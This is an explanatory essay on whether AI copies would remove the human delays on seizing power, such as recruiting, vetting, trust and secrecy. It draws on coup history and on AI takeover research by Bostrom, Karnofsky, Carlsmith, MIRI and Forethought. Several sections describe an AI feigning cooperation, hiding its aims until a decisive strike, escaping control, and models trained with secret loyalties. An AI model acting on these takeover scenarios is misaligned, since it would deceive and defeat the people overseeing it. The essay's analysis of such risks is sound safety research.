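# Human limits on how fast power can be gathered, and whether AI would remove them

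## What are human rate limits on power, and what is the dispute about AI?

A rate limit on power is a step in gathering power that takes a minimum amount of time, no matter how able or rich the person taking it is. People who rose to rule a state, a party or an army usually spent years on such steps. They had to find supporters, learn which were reliable and win over people who preferred to wait and see, and they had to do much of this without alerting anyone able to stop them. Some researchers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could make many of these steps unnecessary, because whoever controls an AI system can run many copies of it at once, at high speed. If they are right, opponents who once had years to react to a bid for power might have only days. Others argue that AI would remove some of the delays but leave the longest ones.

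The argument turns on five limits:

- Recruiting and vetting slow the growth of the group. Vetting means finding out whether a recruit is loyal and competent before trusting them with the plan, and one wrong guess can end the attempt.
- Trust slows dealings with everyone else whose cooperation a new ruler needs, such as officers, officials and financiers. Most of them want to see some promises kept before they commit themselves.
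- One leader's attention slows decisions. A person can read only so many reports in a day and has a limited span of control, which is the number of subordinates one person can direct effectively.
- Lifespan sets a deadline more than a delay. A leader has a few decades of working life, and whatever is unfinished at the end passes to successors who may want something else.
- Secrecy slows all the other work. Plotters who meet rarely and approach candidates one at a time run less risk of exposure, and take longer.

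The limits also reinforce each other. Secrecy slows vetting because a plotter cannot openly ask about a candidate's loyalty, and rushing the vetting puts the secret at risk.

### Preparation, seizure and the detection window

A group bidding for power first prepares, by building support and gathering resources, and then seizes control. Many coups are over within hours or days but depend on months or years of preparation. The seizure may need only a small force. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that a single battalion has sometimes taken over a country, because it controlled what everyone else heard and the rest of the army concluded that it had already won. AI can save little time in a seizure that already takes only hours or days, so the dispute is mainly about preparation.

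Opponents of a bid for power must act within the detection window, the time between the first visible sign of the bid and the point after which nobody can stop it. The window's length depends on how long preparation takes and on how much of it other people can see. If a group needs four years to prepare and an informer exposes it after three, its opponents have a year to respond. If an AI system also needs four years but gives no sign until three days before the end, its opponents have only three days, even though its rise was no faster.

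The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy defends something close to that second case. In *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, he argues that an AI with hostile aims might spend years or even decades gathering resources and influence before it did anything openly hostile. On his account, lifting the lifespan limit would make preparation longer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of artificial superintelligence (ASI), makes a stronger claim about the time available to respond. MIRI's *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* lists as a common false assumption that governments would have time to respond effectively once such a system is in use. Much of its argument is that a superintelligence would avoid causing concern until it was confident that a first strike would succeed.

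"Years would become days" can therefore mean that preparation takes less time or that it is harder to see. Writers on the subject often switch between these meanings, even though evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Copying, speed and parallelism

An AI model consists of weights, which are numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Whoever holds the weights can run copies of the model. Each running copy has the same weights but its own context, the working record of its instructions and what it has done so far. Copying, speed and parallelism are separate properties of such systems, and each is relevant to different limits on power.

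Copying an AI produces another worker with the same skills and dispositions. This would remove the need for recruiting and vetting, because if one copy has proved loyal, the millionth should be loyal too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom included copying among ten advantages of digital minds in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. He wrote that software can fill all the available hardware with faithful copies, whereas a new human starts out helpless and remembers nothing of what its parents learned. Copying also bears on lifespan, because stored weights do not age. But a fault in the weights is present in every copy and can appear in all of them at once, which is called a correlated failure.

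Faster thinking would fit more thought into each day, which would ease the limit on a leader's attention. Bostrom compared neurons, which fire at a peak of about 200 times a second, with microprocessors, which run at about two billion cycles a second, or about ten million times faster. This ratio does not measure how much faster an AI system would think than a person, because the brain makes up for slow components by using a vast number of them together. Bostrom himself wrote in 2014 that the brain's total computing power still compared favourably with that of computers. Faster thinking also would not shorten a wait for somebody else, such as an ally who wants to watch a newcomer for a year.

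Parallelism means doing many things at once. A thousand copies of an AI can hold a thousand conversations while a human leader holds one. Armies and companies also work in parallel, but meetings, misunderstandings and rivalry slow them down. Bostrom thought that a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid these problems. He imagined a billion copies that periodically synchronised their databases, so that each knew whatever any of them had learned during the previous hour. This would require a standard format for memories, which he expected some kinds of digital mind to lack.

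Carl Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023 that software can be copied freely, while hardware costs money each time. Storing a thousand copies of a model's weights on a disk costs almost nothing, but they do nothing until they run, and running them in parallel takes chips and electricity for all thousand. Hadshar also concedes in her interview that although more copies come "at the flick of a button", a shortage of computing power could slow the growth of an AI workforce.

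None of the three properties acts directly on secrecy or on trust, which depends on what other people decide. The usual claim is that a group with an AI workforce would need fewer outsiders, so it would have fewer people to persuade and fewer who might talk. But the AI copies' own actions also leave traces. A plot's hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time or per action, that it is discovered. A million copies with a very low hazard rate per action may still expose a plot sooner than ten careful people would.

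### The early arguments

One early version of the argument concerned software imitations of human brains. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman argued that people could copy such emulations cheaply, and evolutionary pressure would then favour groups of related copies ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Human conspirators may defect if they expect to die for the cause, but a copy that cares only about its group would not have that reason to defect.

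Bostrom's book gave the general argument its best-known form. His takeover scenario, which Katja Grace summarises in her reading-group notes, *Superintelligence 8*, has four phases. Researchers first build a "seed AI" that can help improve itself. The AI then takes over most of the work of improvement, and its abilities rise steeply. In the third phase, covert preparation, it makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to cooperate and, if necessary, escapes human control. The fourth phase, overt implementation, begins once the AI is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. The last two phases correspond to preparation and seizure.

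Bostrom also explained why a single AI would escape a difficulty that human plotters face even when nobody outside suspects them. Imagine a hundred people, sixty of whom could seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could do the same again. Each of the original hundred has a reason to fear the first step, because it shows that the rules no longer protect anyone. An AI that is one unified agent has no internal factions to fear. The argument leaves open the empirical question of whether a million copies with separate contexts would count as one agent in this sense.

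The scenario makes a very large assumption about the AI's abilities. Bostrom lists six "superpowers", including strategy, hacking and social manipulation. An AI has one only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation in that field. It would be odd if human rate limits still held for an AI with such an advantage. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review Grace quotes, doubted that more intelligence would bring correspondingly more power. Bostrom had compared the gap between a superintelligence and a human to that between a human and a lesser animal. Davis asked whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse, since the elephant has a much larger brain but no mastery over the mouse.

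Holden Karnofsky argued for a similar conclusion without assuming superintelligence. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), he imagined an AI that could do roughly what a person can do working remotely from a computer. Using estimates by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he calculated that the computing power needed to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more hardware, and their number might reach billions.

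As an argument about rate limits, this is strongest on recruiting, because no human movement has gained a workforce of that size within a year. It is weaker on the other limits. Karnofsky notes that humans could switch off the servers, so the copies would need property safe from shutdown. He expects them to get it partly by recruiting human allies through payment, deception, threats or promises, so the limits on recruiting and trust would still apply, though on a smaller scale. He also assumes from the start that the AI systems coordinate with one another against humans, and does not try to show that they would.

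In Karnofsky's main scenario, companies gradually spread AI systems through the economy because it is profitable, and the systems mostly behave well while their numbers grow. The people who stand to lose from an AI takeover therefore do most of the preparation for it in full view, and nobody has reason to see it as preparation. Critics might object that there would be warning signs. Karnofsky agrees that there would probably be some, but says that in civil wars and revolutions, people quickly start fighting once they see a chance of success.

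Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) gives a more cautious account. Carlsmith takes the danger seriously, and in 2022 he raised his estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. But he calls the move from "seeks power" to "gets/keeps power" non-trivial and describes several obstacles. Manufacturing and research need infrastructure that other people can notice, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. An AI that outperforms the best individual workers may still fall short of the best human organisations using the best technology, which by then would include AI systems of their own. He does count coordination among copies of an AI as a possible "substantial advantage".

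Carlsmith also expects weaker systems to make clumsy bids for power first. These "warning shots" could lead to recalls, new laws and international agreements, and would in effect lengthen the detection window. He doubts that we can rely on this. A system with better strategic judgement can tell which attempts would fail and does not make them, so the warnings may become rarer just as the systems become more dangerous.

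### People using AI, and AI acting alone

Bostrom, Karnofsky and Carlsmith wrote mainly about AI systems that act for themselves. A person or small group might also use AI to take power, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from Forethought, lists this "human takeover" as a risk separate from AI takeover. Hadshar points out that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon now needs many willing people, and their reluctance limits how extreme the project can be. She expects AI to remove that limit. A head of state might have government and military AI systems trained with a singular loyalty, meaning that they openly obey only him or a small group. Or a company's chief executive might plant a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than the system's apparent users. Hadshar puts less weight on such outright seizures of power than her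 colleague Tom Davidson, who has written on AI-enabled coups, and more on wealth and confusion about what is going on.

A president or chief executive already has legal authority, money and other people's trust, but is still limited by one human's attention and lifespan. An AI acting alone has neither limit, but has to obtain computing power and human help without any recognised right to them. Both cases may depend on how fast institutions adopt AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar, objected that armies buy new technology slowly. Hadshar agreed that procurement can be very slow, but she finds this less reassuring than it sounds, because an army with little practice in checking AI systems might rush to adopt them once a rival did.

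Evidence from history and from AI systems could settle parts of the dispute. If past leaders took years because they had to recruit people, build trust and keep secrets, removing those steps should save much of that time, but it would save little if they were mostly waiting for a war, a crisis or a vacancy. Fast conquests, such as those of the Spanish conquistadors, also need explaining. The claim that AI would remove these limits gains support if large groups of agents (AI systems that pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line) can work together for long periods without coming into conflict, failing together or giving themselves away, and if people come to trust them quickly. It loses support if the agents cannot do this, or if human partners insist on the same long record they would ask of a stranger.

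Removing one limit shortens preparation only as far as the next one allows. Suppose recruiting takes five years and building up weapons and supplies, done at the same time, takes three. An AI that made recruiting instant would cut preparation to three years, not to days. Sceptics of rapid change believe many slow steps would remain in laboratories, factories and public institutions. The defenders' speed matters as much as the attacker's. Ten days is very little for a government whose officials read the reports by hand, but it may be enough for one whose own AI systems already monitor the data centres involved.

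## Why does it take people years to recruit and vet loyal supporters?

A plotter needs helpers but cannot recruit them openly. To learn whether an officer would join a coup, somebody eventually has to mention it to him, and if he is loyal to the government, he can report it. The recruiter can judge a candidate's loyalty only by what he says and does, and an informer takes care to speak and act like a supporter.

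Recruiters therefore tend to reveal their purpose in stages. *Nasser, myself and the Muslim Brotherhood* (Mohieldin, 2012), a chapter of Khaled Mohieldin's memoirs, describes this from the candidate's side. In 1944, when Mohieldin was a young Egyptian officer, a friend took him to meet a Major Mahmud Labib, who spoke cautiously about the nation, with Islamic overtones. Mohieldin discovered only later that Labib ran the military wing of the Muslim Brotherhood, the Islamist movement. Another officer at the meeting, Usman Fawzi, guessed straight away, called the organisation dangerous and refused to see Labib again, so Labib's caution would not have protected him if Fawzi had been an informer.

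### The arithmetic of vetting and growth

Suppose vetting makes each recruit 99 percent likely to be loyal, and each recruit's loyalty is independent of the others'. A group of ten then has a 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, chance of containing no traitors. That chance falls to about 37 percent for a group of 100 and about 5 percent for a group of 300. To have a 90 percent chance of no traitors in a group of 300, a leader would need to vet recruits well enough that only about one in 2,850 is disloyal.

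Even 99 percent reliability is hard to reach. Suppose one officer in ten would report a plot. If a recruiter identifies nine out of ten of these men, but also rejects a fifth of the reliable ones, about 98.6 percent of the officers he accepts will be reliable. To reach 99.9 percent, he would have to identify more than 99 in every 100 of the men who would report him. He could do this by watching candidates for longer, preferably when they had something to gain by talking, but he cannot make those occasions come sooner.

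The calculation leaves out some important factors. An informer who is allowed to recruit may bring in other informers, so bad recruits can come in clusters. On the other hand, a traitor who knows four names does less damage than one who knows them all, which is one reason underground groups divide into cells. Members who were loyal when they joined may also talk later.

Vetting slows a group's growth. If every trusted member can find and vet one new member a year, the group doubles each year, and ten people become 10,240 in ten years. If vetting each recruit takes two years, the group reaches only 320 in ten years. If members hurry and each brings in two people a year, the group triples annually and passes 10,000 in its seventh year. But if the haste lowers the chance that each recruit is loyal from 99 to 97 percent, the chance that a group of 100 has no traitor falls from 37 percent to about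 5 percent.

In *The Theory of the Growth of the Firm* (1959), the economist Edith Penrose argued that businesses face a similar limit, because a firm can grow only as fast as its existing managers can absorb new ones. A firm with money can hire capable strangers, but they do not know the firm or one another, and the existing managers have to teach them, which leaves less time to plan the next expansion. Once the newcomers have settled in, they can help absorb the next intake, so the limit applies to how fast a firm grows and not to how large it eventually becomes.

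Conspirators who recruit too quickly risk prison, not just the loss of efficiency that a firm would suffer. They also can't safely dismiss a bad recruit as a firm can, because that person would become an enemy who knows the plan.

Firms can get around part of Penrose's limit by buying another firm with its managers in place. Plotters do something similar when they recruit a colonel whose regiment already obeys him. They don't have to vet the soldiers, because the soldiers won't learn of the plan until they are carrying it out. This is why a few hundred officers can be enough to take a country, and why their quality matters so much.

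### Loyalty, competence and shortcuts

A recruiter has to judge competence as well as loyalty, and competent people may be less loyal. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin examined this problem in "Dictators and Their Viziers". Gehlbach, a political scientist building on their work, describes the paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence. In the model, a dictator chooses a chief minister, or vizier, whom an enemy may later tempt to change sides. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy will win.

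An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose keeping his post is worth 1 to the vizier, joining a successful plot is worth 2, and joining a failed plot is worth 0, since he would be executed. If three plots in ten would succeed, a vizier who cannot tell which ones expects only 0.6 from joining a plot, so he always stays loyal. A vizier who can tell will betray the dictator in exactly those three cases, even if he is no greedier or more ambitious than the first.

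Egorov and Sonin conclude that dictators, especially weak ones, will sacrifice competence for loyalty. One of them calls their work a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), which gives a rough idea of how things work but is not suited to precise forecasts. Zakharov reaches a similar result with a different argument in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016). An able subordinate can expect a good position under the next ruler too, so he has less reason to work hard to protect the current one.

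The trade-off should be harsher for a plotter than for a dictator, because a plotter has no police to watch his associates and few rewards to offer them. He also needs people who can command troops or run a communications centre, and such people are well placed to see that his plot will probably fail.

Leaders save time by choosing people they already know, or people who would suffer if the leader lost power. A leader has known his brother since childhood, and the brother would probably be punished with him, but few families can supply many good generals. An ethnic group or home region supplies more candidates. Its members may have reason to defend even a leader they dislike, because his enemies will assume they support him. Choosing this way gives everyone left out a grievance. The political scientist Philip Roessler has argued that African rulers who excluded their ethnic rivals from government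 reduced the risk of a coup but increased the risk of civil war.

Shared service is a particularly good substitute for vetting. Officers who trained or fought together saw how their comrades behaved under pressure before there was any plot to expose. But officers from the same academy class tend to have the same rank and skills, and a competent security service knows who their friends are.

Patronage is quicker, since a leader can promise someone money or a ministry in an afternoon. The recipient stays loyal as long as the leader can pay and nobody else offers more. Loyalty based on shared guilt is supposed to last longer, because followers who have committed a crime together can't safely go to the police. In 1869 the Russian revolutionary Sergei Nechaev led members of his secret society in murdering a fellow member, the student Ivan Ivanov, probably in part to bind them to him. The police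 found the body within days, and their investigation destroyed the society.

The Muslim Brotherhood tried to bind Mohieldin and his friend Gamal Abdel Nasser with an oath. After many meetings, several of them with the movement's leader, Hasan el-Banna, the two officers went to a dark room in a Cairo house, placed their hands on a Quran and a gun, and swore total obedience. Mohieldin writes that the ceremony had very little effect on either of them. Nasser already suspected that the Brotherhood wanted to use the officers for its own ends, and by 1947 both men had drifted away. Mohieldin may have played down the tie in his memoir, but the Brotherhood had clearly misjudged two of the recruits it most wanted.

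### The Free Officers, 1949–1952

Nasser later led the Free Officers, the secret group of soldiers who overthrew King Farouk of Egypt on 23 July 1952. According to Dessouki's *Free Officers, Egypt*, some historians date the group to 1942, when Britain gave the king an ultimatum, and others to the 1948 war with Israel. In July or September 1949, five officers formed what is usually counted as the first cell, and the group recruited mainly from that year until the coup. Members worked in cells and sections with separate functions, under a committee headed by Nasser.

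The group kept no register of its members. Dessouki reports that no one tried to draw one up until the presidency of Anwar Sadat (1970 to 1981), who wanted to give the members a special pension. Any figure for the group's size is therefore an estimate, and one is about 300. To grow from five to 300 in three years, a group has to double about every six months, twice as fast as in the example where each member vets one recruit a year.

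The Free Officers could manage this because they had done much of the vetting before 1949. Nasser had known Sadat and Abdel Hakim Amer since the late 1930s, and the three had talked about toppling the monarchy at their first posting. During the 1940s Amer looked for sympathetic officers in different branches of the armed forces and brought Nasser a complete file on each. The Brotherhood helped without meaning to. Mohieldin's list of officers who often attended its meetings in private homes includes Nasser and four others who later sat with him on the council that ruled Egypt after the coup. *Meet the Free Officers of Egypt's Revolutionary Command Council* (El-Gundy and Abdel Kodos, 2015) profiles that council, which also included two brothers, Gamal and Salah Salem. The inner circle took about fourteen years to form, counting from the first friendships.

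The Free Officers recruited among friends, so most of them were in their early thirties and none of the founders was a general. They needed a senior figure whom the public and the troops would respect, and chose Muhammad Naguib, a popular veteran of the 1948 war. In the months before the coup, Naguib ran for president of the officers' club in Cairo and beat the king's candidate. The vote gave the plotters some idea of how the officer corps felt without their having to mention a coup to any of the voters.

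Their caution kept them safe for three years, but they were apparently discovered shortly before the coup. According to The Friday Times' *After the coup 1952*, they had planned to act on 2–3 August. On 19 July Naguib learned through a cabinet leak that the king had a list of the dissenting officers and was about to arrest them, so they moved early, on the night of 22–23 July. Foreign Exchanges' *Today in Middle Eastern history* also reports that Naguib discovered the king knew their names, though both are short popular accounts and may rest on the same source. Neither explains how the king got the list. If each of the 300 members was 99 percent reliable, we would expect about three bad recruits, so it would not be surprising if one of them had supplied it.

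The three years the Free Officers took do not show how long a coup requires. Dessouki judges that their plan was poorly thought out and succeeded through coincidence and luck. There was also fighting around British bases in the Suez Canal Zone and growing disorder in Egyptian politics in the years before the coup, so the Free Officers may have been waiting for an opportunity as well as for members. Nobody has measured how much of the three years went on each. Plots that never got beyond a few friends leave historians little to study, which makes it even harder to say how long recruiting usually takes.

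Vetting members for the coup also did not establish whom they would obey afterwards. The Free Officers ranged from Islamists to leftists, and they soon fell out. By the end of 1954 Nasser had put Naguib under house arrest and taken his place.

Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that a leader who comes to power through a coup has a good opportunity to remove the people who put him there, because few of the remaining officers are willing to attempt another coup at once. In her model, the officers compare their present chance of ousting the leader, *p*₁, with their chance after a purge, *p*₂/(1 + *c*), where *p*₂ is what their later chance would have been without the purge and *c* is the severity of the purge. If *p*₁ is 0.2 and *p*₂ is 0.6, the leader can choose a *c* of 2, which lowers their later chance to 0.2. This equals their present chance, so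 they do not rebel. If he purges more severely than that, they do better to strike immediately.

Sudduth tested the argument on military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003, and reports strong support for it. Sudduth also describes how Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif of Pakistan dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 and appointed a successor while Musharraf was out of the country. Musharraf's supporters refused the successor's orders. Within 17 hours of the announcement, the army had taken over the key state buildings and arrested both Sharif and his appointee. Sharif trusted the new chief, but the new chief had not had time to win the obedience of the officers below him.

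### When people join faster than anyone can vet them

Some movements have grown far faster than the Free Officers. The Bolsheviks, the Russian revolutionary party led by Lenin, had about 24,000 members in early 1917. By the party's own count, it had about 80,000 in April and 240,000 at its congress that summer, a tenfold rise in roughly five months. If each member, including new recruits, had vetted one person a year, the same growth would have taken more than three years. The figures are rough and the party had reason to inflate them, but it clearly grew very quickly.

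The Bolsheviks could recruit quickly in 1917 because they hardly vetted new members. After the February Revolution the party was legal, and workers could join it through their factories. An informer among them would have learned little that was not already in the party's newspapers. The leaders who voted in October to prepare an insurrection had mostly known each other for years in prison, exile or underground work. Even long acquaintance did not guarantee loyalty. Before the war Roman Malinovsky had sat on the party's Central Committee while working for the police, and Lenin defended him until the police files came to light in 1917. The party did much of its vetting of ordinary members after it had won, expelling about a quarter of them in 1921.

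The Taliban, the Islamist movement that took over most of Afghanistan, began as a small band near Kandahar in 1994. They captured the city that November, Herat in September 1995 and Kabul in September 1996. The journalist Ahmed Rashid writes in *Taliban* (2000) that some 12,000 Afghan and Pakistani students had joined them by December 1994. Many came in groups from religious schools, where teachers already knew them. Pakistan also supported the movement. The founders around Mullah Omar were mostly men from the same region who had studied together or fought Soviet forces in the 1980s, so the Taliban, like the Free Officers, started with a core that had formed before the movement did.

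Many local commanders joined the Taliban later because they expected it to win or were paid to change sides. Such allies could be dangerous. In May 1997 the northern general Abdul Malik joined the Taliban and let its forces into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Within days his men turned on them, and hundreds of Taliban fighters died.

The political scientist Naunihal Singh studied this kind of joining in his book on military coups, *Seizing Power* (2014). Earlier writers had treated coups either as battles, which the stronger side wins, or as elections, in which officers choose the side they prefer, according to Orbach's 2017 review, *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*. Singh treats them as coordination games, in which an officer joins the side he expects most others to join, even if he dislikes it, because nobody wants to be on the losing side or to start a civil war. Singh interviewed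 officers from both sides of several coups in Ghana, and most told him that their political beliefs had little to do with their choice.

Suppose that joining a successful coup brings an officer a gain of 1, while joining a failed one brings a loss of 10. Joining is worthwhile only if he thinks the coup has more than about a 91 percent chance of success, so he stays out even if he puts the chance at 80 percent. A radio announcement that the army has already gone over may push thousands of officers past that threshold at once, even if it is false. This is why Singh advises plotters to seize the broadcasting stations and announce that they have won rather than explain why they are right. He also finds that coups led by senior generals succeed more often, since generals have more influence over what other officers believe. This may explain why the Free Officers looked for a general.

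The same calculation shows why a plot's first members are so hard to find. When there are only five plotters, nobody can reasonably put the plot's chances of success at 91 percent. Anyone who joins at that stage must be acting from conviction, friendship or a taste for danger, or be an informer, and the recruiter has to work out which. Once the radio has announced victory, new supporters' motives matter much less because the plot is no longer a secret they could betray.

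Orbach accepts the general theory but thinks Singh takes it too far. Singh's statistics cover coup attempts between 1950 and 2000, and seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Belief mattered more in older coups. In February 1936 junior officers led more than a thousand Japanese soldiers into central Tokyo, and on the first day some undecided officers seemed ready to join them. Then the emperor, whom even the rebels regarded as divine, ordered the army to put them down, and their support disappeared. When German officers tried to overthrow Hitler in July 1944, many colleagues believed their assurances that the whole army was with them, but stopped believing them when the radio announced that Hitler was alive. In Turkey in 2016 rebels occupied a major television station and broadcast to the country, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded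 the rebels' tanks.

These objections concern what makes officers expect one side to win. They do not imply that a coup has to vet the officers who join once it is under way, and in Tokyo and Berlin the latecomers left as quickly as they had joined. A leader can therefore gain thousands of followers in a few months, or an army in a day, without knowing much about any of them. He cannot recruit people this way if they must know the plan before it is public. In the Egyptian case, at most a few hundred people had to know, and the officers at the centre had known one another for years. A new leader may need only months to organise such a circle if he already belongs to it, but will probably need years if he has to build it from strangers. The historical cases are too few, and too many of them are successes, to give a reliable minimum.

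## Would copying an AI do away with recruiting and vetting?

The Free Officers needed at most a few hundred people who would neither refuse nor inform. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a future plotter might need almost nobody. They begin by noting that even a dictator depends on people who can say no, a point Hadshar also makes in her interview. In the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, for example, the US attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating President Nixon.

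If AI systems can do these jobs better and more cheaply than people, including physical jobs if they control robots, Forethought expects companies and armies to automate because their rivals do. Each job they automate removes a person who could have refused. A head of state with an automated army would not have to find a colonel whose regiment obeys him. The argument assumes that AI will become far more capable than anything that existed in 2025 and that governments and armies will put it in important positions.

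These systems would not obey one man by default, and there would probably be pressure to make them follow the law. But a head of state has legitimate authority, laws are often ambiguous, and somebody has to decide which instruction takes priority when two conflict. In one of the report's scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots at a time of international tension. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, without making clear which comes first. The robots then carry out some of his illegal orders. This is a singular loyalty, and the leader doesn't have to hide it. He only has to win an argument about how the systems should behave, perhaps long before anyone suspects him of planning a coup.

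A secret loyalty would take more technical work. Davidson and his colleagues imagine the chief executive of an AI company who has already replaced his employees with obedient AI systems. He orders them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation gives its successors the same loyalty, and eventually an army buys robots that run on one of them. Only the chief executive has to know. They distinguish this from a backdoor, which is a fixed response to a rare input such as a code word, because a secretly loyal system would pursue its real master's interests flexibly, as a spy does. In 2025 the three researchers thought it would be very difficult to put such a loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing.

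A ruler with an AI workforce could also replace the allies who had helped him, without the careful timing that Sudduth describes in purges after coups. People who foresee this have a reason not to help him, so a plotter who still needs a few human allies may find them harder to recruit than Nasser did.

### How many copies could one company run?

Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a model that outperforms top human experts. A copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as many as an average US worker, so the copies might do the work of between 5 million and 50 billion people. The range is wide because the estimate assumes that AI will get as much out of each calculation as the human brain does, and nobody knows how many calculations the brain performs, so Forethought uses a range from 10^13 to 10^17 a second.

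On these figures, the company would need about 100 million of Nvidia's H100s, the chips that analysts use as a yardstick. A million copies (5 million divided by five) at 10^17 calculations a second each would need 10^23 a second in total, as would ten billion copies at 10^13 each. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 a second.

Nobody is close to having the equivalent of 100 million H100s yet. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s and Google DeepMind's at 1.58 million. OpenAI would need about 57 times as much. Its capacity quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and at that pace it would pass 100 million around the end of 2028. If it only doubled each year, it would get there in late 2031. The 2030 date is therefore plausible, but it depends on several more years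 of very rapid growth. At the efficiency of OpenAI's 2025 fleet, which used 1.9 gigawatts, 100 million H100s would need about 109 gigawatts, although newer chips do more with the same power.

The estimate may also overstate how much of that hardware does useful work. Chips that run language models usually operate well below their peak speed. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in 2025, and assumes that it used only 5 to 30 percent of their capacity. If a brain performs 10^15 calculations a second, that is enough for about 100,000 human-equivalent workers, compared with 480,000 at full capacity. A similar discount would cut Forethought's numbers to about a fifth.

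Epoch prefers to count tokens, the word fragments in which language models read and write. It estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, which would make GPT-5 equal to 80 million people. But on software tasks set by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what a person does in an hour. On that basis it equalled between 2.4 million and 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods into a central estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do at all. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* makes the much bolder prediction that a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent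 copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027.

The difference between millions and billions matters much less to a plotter who needs the equivalent of 300 officers than to someone who wants to replace a civil service. Epoch AI put the cost of a debugging task at $1 to $10 with GPT-5, compared with $50 to $100 for the hour a software engineer would take. At those 2025 prices, 300 digital workers doing 1,800 hours of such work a year would cost between $540,000 and $5.4 million. OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026. Neither hardware nor money would stop a large AI company, or a government, from running a few hundred copies. But the copies would also have to be capable of a conspirator's work, and GPT-5 could not have done a colonel's job.

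### What copying does to the risk

Vetting takes roughly the same time for each recruit. If it takes 200 hours to vet one person, it takes 200,000 hours to vet a thousand. An AI model needs vetting once, however many copies run. Suppose a thorough audit takes 50,000 hours. That is far longer than it takes to vet ten people, but less than it takes to vet any group of more than 250. Each new model needs another audit, because a successor with different weights may have different dispositions.

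A model is also easier to test than a person in one respect. An auditor can put it through thousands of invented temptations, restarting it after each so that it remembers none of them, whereas a recruiter can stage a false approach to an officer perhaps once before the officer becomes suspicious.

A leader with a thousand recruits who each have a 1 percent chance of being disloyal should expect ten traitors. The chance that there are none is about one in 23,000. If he instead runs a thousand copies of a model that he thinks has a 1 percent chance of being disloyal, the expected number of traitors is still ten, but there is a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance that every copy is a traitor.

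Vetting one AI and copying it would help a plotter enormously, because a single informer among a thousand recruits can ruin him. For a ruler who already holds power, copying may be riskier. The rest of a regiment of a thousand can deal with ten disloyal soldiers, but a whole regiment that changes sides at once may bring him down. This could happen even without a hidden loyalty, since an enemy who finds an input that confuses or hijacks one copy can use it against all the others. Forethought makes this point about a country that relies on a single AI project, where one secret loyalty or security flaw would affect every military system at once.

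A government can protect itself by buying models from several suppliers. If it uses ten models, each with an independent 1 percent risk of being disloyal, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to almost 10 percent, but the chance that all ten are is negligible. A government can survive one bad supplier, but a plotter would do better with a single model because one informer would ruin the plot. The risks may not be fully independent, since companies sometimes train their models on text generated by other companies' models.

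The 1 percent is harder to check for a model than for officers. The figure for officers could in principle be based on a record of how often men like them have betrayed plots, but nobody has a record of past models in comparable situations, so the figure for a model is just someone's degree of confidence.

Copying an AI doesn't remove the trade-off between loyalty and competence either. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a competent vizier is dangerous because he can tell when betraying the ruler would benefit him. A competent AI system could also tell, so it would be safer than the vizier only if its training had left it with no aim that betrayal could serve. Good behaviour doesn't prove that it has no such aim, just as it doesn't for a human informer.

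### Are copies loyal to one another, or to an owner?

Copies of an AI with identical weights can have different aims, because a model disposed to serve whoever is instructing it will serve different users. If a company sells the same model to a president and to his main opponent, each copy will work for the customer whose instructions it has received. A leader who wants a loyal AI workforce must either train the loyalty into the weights or control what every copy reads.

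Richard Ngo's essay *AGIs as collectives* discusses large groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities. He expected people to copy a capable system many times to get more work from it. The copies might start out identical, but he thought each would cooperate only as far as it suited that copy. Because members might have different goals, he expected such a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than one equally intelligent AI, although competition among the members could also push the group towards dangerous behaviour. A reader's comment under the essay distinguishes copies that share a stretch of memory from copies that share only the network. Two copies that split an hour ago have a plan in common, while two that started from scratch share only what training gave them.

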